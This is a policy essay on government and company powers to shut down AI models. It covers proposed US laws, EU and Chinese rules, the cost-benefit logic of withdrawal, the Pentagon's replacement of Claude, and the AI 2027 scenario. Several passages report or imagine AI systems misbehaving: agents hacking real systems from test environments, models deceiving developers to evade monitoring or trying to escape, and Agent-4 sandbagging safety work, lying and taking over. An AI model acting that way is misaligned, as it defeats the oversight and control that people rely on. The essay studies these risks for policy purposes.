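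Some exclusion makes sense because researchers often provoke models into lying or resisting shutdown to study the behavior, and a developer that had to report every such result might run fewer tests. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law, handles this better. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its July test to elicit hacking but did not ask the agents to hide things from OpenAI. Congress could borrow this wording and add that anything a model does to a computer outside the test always counts as a reportable incident.

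Even with a perfect definition, the law would have been too slow to interrupt the attack, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as an incident and used all 15 days, its report would have arrived on July 12, around the time of the attack. A report on the agent that staff noticed in late May could have arrived a month earlier. The deadline for reporting defections should probably be a day or two, with the details to follow.

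### A narrower power in Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also let the government block a model, but under much stricter conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could do so only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

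Anthropic's draft has an advantage over the Kill Switch Act because it does not require anyone to wait for an incident. But it requires too much expected harm to suit early defections. Suppose a company's accounting model has stolen $2 million and hidden the theft. That would be an excellent warning about every copy of the model and would count as a covered incident under Lieu's bill. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that something hundreds of times worse was about to happen.

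The procedure favors the company as well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how a shutdown would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. A judge could still consider that harm, but might give more weight to the harms listed in the law.

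Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, partly because Anthropic's draft would make models much harder to block.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, having lost its two best products to an unexplained letter. But the June order concerned possible misuse, where a few days' delay for a court hearing might be acceptable.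 A defecting model could use those days to copy itself or hide what it had done.

### California, New York, Europe and China

California's legislature passed a shutdown bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run, the model and any derivatives under the developer's control, and would have had to write down the conditions for doing so. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model.

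This would have applied to an internal prototype, because the duties started before training and did not depend on a sale. The bill would not have required developers to shut down downloaded copies outside their control. It also would not have let an official order a shutdown directly, although the attorney general could have sought a court order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act uses the same $100 million figure and is open to the same objection.

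A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* lists its main duties as disclosing safety protocols and reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so state officials may learn about a dangerous prototype that no customer has seen. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down or allows officials to order a shutdown.

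The two laws may not last long in their present form. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. In November Trahan described a revised version that would keep state laws wherever they protect people better. If Congress overrides the state laws without creating a federal shutdown power, officials could lose some of their early warnings.

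The European Union already has a shutdown power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while a recall takes it back from existing users or disables it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which equals 30 days of the largest daily fine in the Kill Switch Act.

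The Commission can act before an incident occurs, and it can evaluate a model itself. Before making a request, it may negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. This process seems well suited to a fault that becomes clear over several weeks. It is less suited to the first hours of a defection because Article 93 contains no emergency timetable. The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably could not have used it against OpenAI's prototype.

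Interim rules from 2023 allow China's regulators to order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The rules exempt organizations that develop such systems without offering them to the public in China, so internal models are again left out. China's general emergency planning, which now includes AI, has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that the first two phases still lacked concrete mechanisms for advanced AI. It proposed adding something like the safety policies of Western developers, in which companies test for dangerous abilities and plan precautions in advance. China may be able to stop a public service faster than the United States, but officials would still depend on a developer to tell them about a model that only its staff use.

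### Misuse, mistakes and attacks on the switch

The power to shut down models also gives a government leverage over the companies that make them. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain declaration in court. A government in a similar dispute could threaten a shutdown to make a company drop its limits on military use. The company might give in to the threat alone, and a court would then have no order to review.

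The Kill Switch Act offers some protection, since the secretary must consult two other officials, explain the order to Congress and defend it in court. But the president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them, and the company's first appeal goes to the secretary who issued the order. Just before the June order, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Requiring an outside finding would make it harder for the government to punish a disfavored company. In an emergency, though, there may be no time for a full assessment, so the outside body would have to review the order after it took effect.

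Officials can also make honest mistakes. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that appeals on the last permitted day could wait a week for an answer. If its model earns $10 billion a year, the company would lose about $190 million in revenue during that week, and customers could lose much more. The bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but doesn't require the secretary to do so when issuing an order. A right to compensation after a clearly unjustified shutdown would make officials more careful, though it might also make them hesitate when the danger is real.

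A law could let the department stop a model immediately but have the order expire after, say, three days unless a judge extended it. Federal judges in the United States can already issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses within 14 days unless the court extends it. After a suspected defection, investigators could use the three days to find out whether the alarm was real. The time limit would also give officials less leverage over a company they disliked, because they would soon have to show a judge their evidence.

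The CyberScoop piece objects that the switch itself is dangerous, and compares it to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government a way to listen in. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw in the built-in access. On this view, if the law requires every leading developer to have a kill switch, attackers will know exactly what to look for, and the damage they could do grows as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents.

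The comparison is not very close, because the Clipper Chip gave the government access it would not otherwise have had, whereas AI developers can already turn off the models they host, as Anthropic did in June. Under the bill, the company would keep the controls and officials would send it an order. An attacker who broke into those controls could still do great harm, and a faster, more automatic switch would be easier to abuse. Companies could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a full shutdown, keeping the controls on a separate network, and moving critical customers to a tested fallback when the model stops. The fallback would limit the damage from a false order as well as from an attack.

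The same piece questions whether foreign governments would want American agents that Washington can turn off. The worry is reasonable, but the June order had already shown that Washington could use export law to cut off foreigners, with no published standard and little warning. A statute with clear conditions and a right of appeal might reassure foreign customers more than no statute would. It would reassure them further if they could appeal too, because under the Kill Switch Act only the developer can challenge an order.

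## Whether a shutdown would be ordered once the economy depends on AI

A legal power to stop a model and a tested switch for doing so are both useless if nobody decides to use them, and that decision gets harder as people come to rely on the model. Karnofsky expected the world to keep using AI despite scattered early incidents. The simplest reason to think he was right is that stopping could do so much economic damage.

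### A rule for withdrawing a model

On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, people should withdraw a model if:

chance of disaster × share of the risk that withdrawal removes × loss in a disaster > cost of withdrawal

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a little less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and withdrawing the model would remove half the risk. The other half might come from copies beyond the developer's reach or from other models with the same fault. If withdrawal costs $50 billion, it is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. These numbers are hypothetical, like the others in this table:

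| Situation | Cost of withdrawal | Share of risk removed | Chance of disaster that justifies withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest dependence on the model | $50 billion | 50% | 1% |
| Ten times as much dependence | $500 billion | 50% | 10% |
| The same heavy dependence, with a fallback that keeps 80% of the service | $100 billion | 50% | 2% |
| The same fallback, with a 30% chance that it shares the flaw | $100 billion | 35% | 2.9% |

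The model is equally dangerous in the first two rows, but withdrawing it costs ten times as much in the second. In the earlier example of false alarms, about 89% of the alarms that investigators confirmed were real. If a model that has defected has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, a confirmed alarm puts the chance of disaster at about 4.5%. That easily justifies withdrawal at a cost of $50 billion, but it is less than half of what would justify it at $500 billion. People could therefore have good monitoring, know that their model had probably defected, reason correctly, and still leave it running. If they have the fallback, they should withdraw the model, even if the fallback might share the flaw.

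The rule adds up everyone's losses, but no decision-maker bears all of them. A developer that withdraws its model loses revenue at once and may lose customers for good. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. Anthropic would presumably owe most of that money even while a model was switched off.

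In a disaster, though, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $100 billion by withdrawing its model. Counting only its own losses, it should withdraw the model if the chance of disaster exceeds 20%, which is twice the world's threshold in the second row. But if customers bore nearly all the disruption and the developer lost only $20 billion, its threshold would be 4%, and it might withdraw a model that the world would be better off keeping. Politicians also have a reason to avoid a shutdown, because voters will blame them for the disruption and will never see the disaster that the shutdown prevented.

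Rivals also affect the decision. If competitors keep running models with the same fault, withdrawing one model might remove a tenth of the risk instead of half. In the second row, that would raise the threshold from 10% to 50%. A developer or country that fears falling behind will also count losing its lead as a harm, even if the world as a whole is no worse off when a rival takes the lead.

Some losses are hard to put a price on, such as the deaths that might follow if a hospital's systems stopped, or a disaster that might kill everyone. If someone values the loss from extinction at a thousand times the $10 trillion in the table, the threshold in the second row falls to 0.01%, and almost any suspicion would justify a shutdown. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would consider a shutdown on the same evidence a ruinous overreaction. Much of the disagreement about whether to stop a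 model would probably be about the size of the possible loss, which monitoring can do little to settle.

### Keeping a model after catching it

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has argued since 2024 that catching an AI system trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* looks at what a developer might do next with a model it knows is secretly working against it.

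Keeping such a model could be justified. A careful developer might think that the model's work would reduce the danger from other companies' AI systems by more than the model added. If so, withdrawing it would increase the total risk. The developer would also have learned something from the attempt it caught, so the next attempt should be easier to stop. Shlegeris guessed that continuing to use the model with mostly the same precautions would bring only one to five times the risk the developer had already run before it caught the model. That is reassuring only if the earlier risk was small, and he thought that companies should keep using such a model only in truly desperate circumstances.

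Redwood Research's proposal to halt all equally capable models until a group of independent experts allows a restart is much stricter than what Shlegeris expects companies to do. The company would also have to disclose what it had found, and the experts would have to believe that using the model was the company's best way to reduce risk. These requirements would apply even if the company thought it had found and fixed the cause.

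A company looking for reasons not to shut down a model would usually find some. After OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found four cases, or about one in 35,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A manager could call this a rare mishap in a badly sealed test, and might be right, but the rate would also be low if a dangerous model acted only when it had an unusually good opportunity.

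Governments may not do much better. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) used COVID-19 as his example of a warning that brought no adequate response. He considered the counterargument that the response depends on the seniority of the officials who argue for sensible measures. If so, it would help to have such people in office before the warning comes.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

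*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional vote on whether to stop using a model that may have defected. The model, Agent-4, belongs to an American company called OpenBrain. It does research better than any human and runs the company's cybersecurity. In September 2027, its predecessor, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to.

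After learning of these signs, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3 to design a more transparent system. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the entire project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover.

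Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or quickly negotiate a treaty. The chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed.

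In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own interests. When China later offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. The AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone.

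In the other ending, the vote is 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain still keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies communicate, so that they have to write to one another in English. Researchers then isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. Because the versions cannot coordinate, their lies contradict one another, and this persuades the leaders to shut the model down. Older models take over its work. The safer system that follows speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead.

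The writers chose both results, so the votes are not evidence of what a real committee would do. But the arguments are plausible, and the same evidence leads to opposite decisions when two members change their minds. The decision would also depend heavily on the voting rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a single "no-go" from any station is enough to hold a rocket launch. Under that rule the committee would have stopped Agent-4 in both endings, because at least four members opposed using it each time. The rule would also lead a real committee to order many more unnecessary stops, so it would suit a short pause better than an indefinite shutdown.

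The race may be closer in reality. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind. The US government could order all three to stop, but a company that stopped alone would have less time to investigate before it lost its lead.

### A popular model comes back

People can become attached to a model even when they have a better one. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 because of its flattery, but many users protested when the company removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

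OpenAI gave up little by bringing GPT-4o back, and might have refused if it had thought the model was acting against the company. Still, some of the people a model has flattered will defend it, and they may be the least likely to believe that anything is wrong with it. A misaligned model that people enjoy using would also have such defenders, whether or not it was trying to gain their support.

Outages are a less useful guide. Most users can put off their work when an AI service fails for an afternoon, but they could not do so for a month. The June 2026 withdrawal lasted longer, but it removed models that had been on sale for only three days. A better test is a case where an organization has to give up a model it has used for months.

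### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The US Defense Department had to do this in 2026. Anthropic won a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military find targets and decide which to strike first.

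Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Hegseth announced that the department would stop using the company's products. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

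Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI had a deal to put its models on the classified networks, according to Scientific American. Yet the military kept using Claude in its Iran campaign while it waited for the replacement, as McNamee reported, citing The Washington Post. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer expected it to take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another system (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

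In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes when its leaders realized how much they relied on an AI model and what losing access would mean. It is hard to prepare for a model's withdrawal when nobody has estimated the effects.

Some users expected replacing Claude to take far longer than 180 days. A consultant told Fine Day Radio that certifying replacement systems could take 12 to 18 months. An official said staff were now searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, work that Claude had done for them. The information chief of one federal agency planned to drag out the removal in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline, according to Stone, Alper and Satter (2026), in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*.

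The military took a little more than six months to move its classified work off Anthropic's models. On September 10, 188 days after the order, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By October 11, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said that the military had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

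Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models, and Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. An official was less positive, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. Much of that gap arose because staff could not use the government's unclassified AI platform to build agents or connect it to their email. But an organization that loses a model also loses connections like these, and installing another model does not restore them.

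The case is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. A large organization gave up a model that it was using in a war, and it finished in about six months, though some users had feared it would take 18. But the department was angry with its supplier and did not believe the model was attacking it. If Claude had been defecting, it would have had months to do so from inside a targeting system.

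### Quick and slow withdrawals

A deadline of several months can be reasonable even when people take the danger seriously. Suppose that dropping a model immediately would cost $500 billion and remove half of the coming year's risk of a $10 trillion disaster. Phasing it out over six months would cost $100 billion but remove only a quarter of the risk, because the model would still be running for half the year. If the chance of disaster that year is below 4%, neither option is worthwhile. Between 4% and 16%, the phase-out is better, and above 16%, dropping the model immediately is better.

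This assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year. A misaligned model that learns it has six months left might act before then, even with a low chance of success, so a phase-out could remove much less than a quarter of the risk. The Pentagon announced its deadline on social media. That did no harm in a contract dispute, but people who suspect a model of defecting should not let it learn the deadline.

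A fallback makes the phase-out less attractive. If the fallback cut the cost of an immediate withdrawal from $500 billion to $100 billion, the withdrawal would cost no more than the phase-out and would remove twice as much of the risk.

### What companies have been willing to stop

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and Anthropic delayed its newest model, which shows that AI companies will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of both companies also publicly agreed in September that AI was advancing too fast.

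None of these pauses took away a model that customers were already using. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's delay applied only to unreleased models, so the companies gave up only time and future sales. OpenAI came closest to withdrawing a model in use when it restricted its own researchers' access to its most advanced models, but it soon restored part of that access. The pauses are good evidence that companies will stop building models, but weaker evidence that they will shut down models people depend on.

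The public would probably support a shutdown at first. According to Lieu, the poll in which 86% of voters wanted companies to keep the ability to shut down AI found support in both parties. But voters who favor that ability may still object when someone uses it on a service they need. Lieu also noted that American agencies already order contaminated food off the shelves and recall dangerous toys and cars. Those recalls are tolerable largely because people can buy other food and toys, and a recalled car usually needs only a repair. An AI model with no good substitute would be more like a city's water supply, which officials hesitate to cut off even when they suspect contamination.

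### Reducing the cost of a withdrawal

The most direct way to make a withdrawal less disruptive is a drill, in which the organization switches off its main model during real work, runs on the fallback and records what fails. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outsiders to observe such tests, because they consider an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact." They also want companies to publish figures on their decisions and how long checking took. A bank could likewise publish how long it needed to restore payments without its main model. Regulators could then use measurements instead of guesses to judge how disruptive a shutdown would be.

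Short drills understate the disruption a long withdrawal would cause, for the same reason that outages do, so some departments should occasionally go without the model for a week or more. Longer drills would also show whether the staff can still do the work. The Pentagon's analysts could go back to Excel in 2026 because they had used it until recently. After five years of asking an AI system instead, they might have forgotten how, or the people who remembered might have left.

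Drills to test fallbacks cost money every year, even if no model ever has to be withdrawn. If there is a 2% chance each year that a country has to withdraw a model, and tested fallbacks would cut the cost from $500 billion to $100 billion, the fallbacks save $8 billion a year on average. They are worth more than that, because they also make it worthwhile to withdraw a model on weaker evidence. A single company has less reason to pay for fallbacks, since much of the benefit goes to others and a competitor without them can charge less. Regulators could require drills of every company that provides an essential service, so that no company would lose business by running them.

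Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several suppliers. Having several suppliers helps most if each one's model is already connected to the systems staff use, rather than just under contract. The remaining suppliers also need enough spare computing capacity to serve everyone who switches. Suppose four companies of equal size each use 80% of their capacity. If one has to withdraw its models, the other three can take on three quarters of its work. If each uses 90%, the other three can take on only a third. Customers could pay suppliers to keep spare capacity, much as electricity companies pay for reserve power plants, and hospitals and emergency services could have first claim on it.

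A shutdown harms customers less when there are several suppliers, but the developer loses more, because customers who can switch in an hour may never come back. Officials would then find a shutdown easier to order, though the developer might be more reluctant to start one. The economy loses nothing when a customer moves to an equally good rival. Rivals could therefore reasonably promise that, for some months after a safety withdrawal, they will serve the withdrawn model's customers only on temporary contracts. Competition authorities would have to approve such a promise, since companies could use it to divide up the market.

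Limits on AI in critical functions reduce the cost of a withdrawal by preventing dependence. A government might let AI systems advise the operators of a power grid but require people to make the final decisions. Society would then give up some of what the AI system could have done, even when there is no emergency. In the example of the 2% chance, limits that saved as much as the fallbacks would be worth up to $8 billion a year in avoided disruption, and broad limits would probably cost more than that. Narrow limits make sense where an interruption could kill people and no fallback works, and for the systems that developers would need to shut down a model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 to run its cybersecurity, even though it may have to shut Agent-4 down.

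The graduated restrictions that Lieu favors would cost less than a shutdown but remove less of the risk. If a restriction cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, it would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 1%, well below the chance needed to justify a $500 billion shutdown. But officials may use a restriction as an excuse for going no further. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, extra training only hides the signs of misalignment. In the better ending, locking the shared memory limits what the copies can do together and helps the researchers get the evidence they need for a shutdown. Officials should prefer restrictions that make the model easier to investigate, and should set a date for deciding whether to go further.

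Compensation mostly moves the cost from one party to another, but it can still change the decision. If the developer has to compensate its customers, it will be slower to withdraw a model. If a public fund or insurance pool pays instead, the developer has less reason to wait, but customers who expect to be paid have less reason to maintain a fallback. To counter this, the fund could pay full compensation only to firms that had passed a recent drill. Governments would also have to settle who pays when the costs cross borders. After the Pentagon's decision, University of Oxford (2026) warned that allies using Claude in shared military systems might have to remove it too, and that nobody had settled who would bear the cost. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which gets Claude through Palantir, was among those exposed.

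Joint commitments among rivals deal with the fear of falling behind. If every leading company pauses models with the same fault, the pause removes more of the risk and none of them falls behind the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, and that the same is true of countries. They cite as a precedent a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

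The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would disrupt the economy less than a general shutdown, because it spares current, safe applications. That makes it easier to accept, but the first serious defection could well come from a model already in use, so a commitment meant for early defections would have to cover those models too. It could be much narrower in other ways. For example, it could require each company to suspend its models trained with a particular method until it has checked them. Companies would have to tell one another enough about their training to know whose models were affected, and they might resist that more than the pause itself.

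Governments could also remove the competition by force. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the leading projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This lets OpenBrain use a slower, safer model. But China, afraid it will never catch up with America, considers going to war, and some leaders of the merged project start to consider taking over the world.
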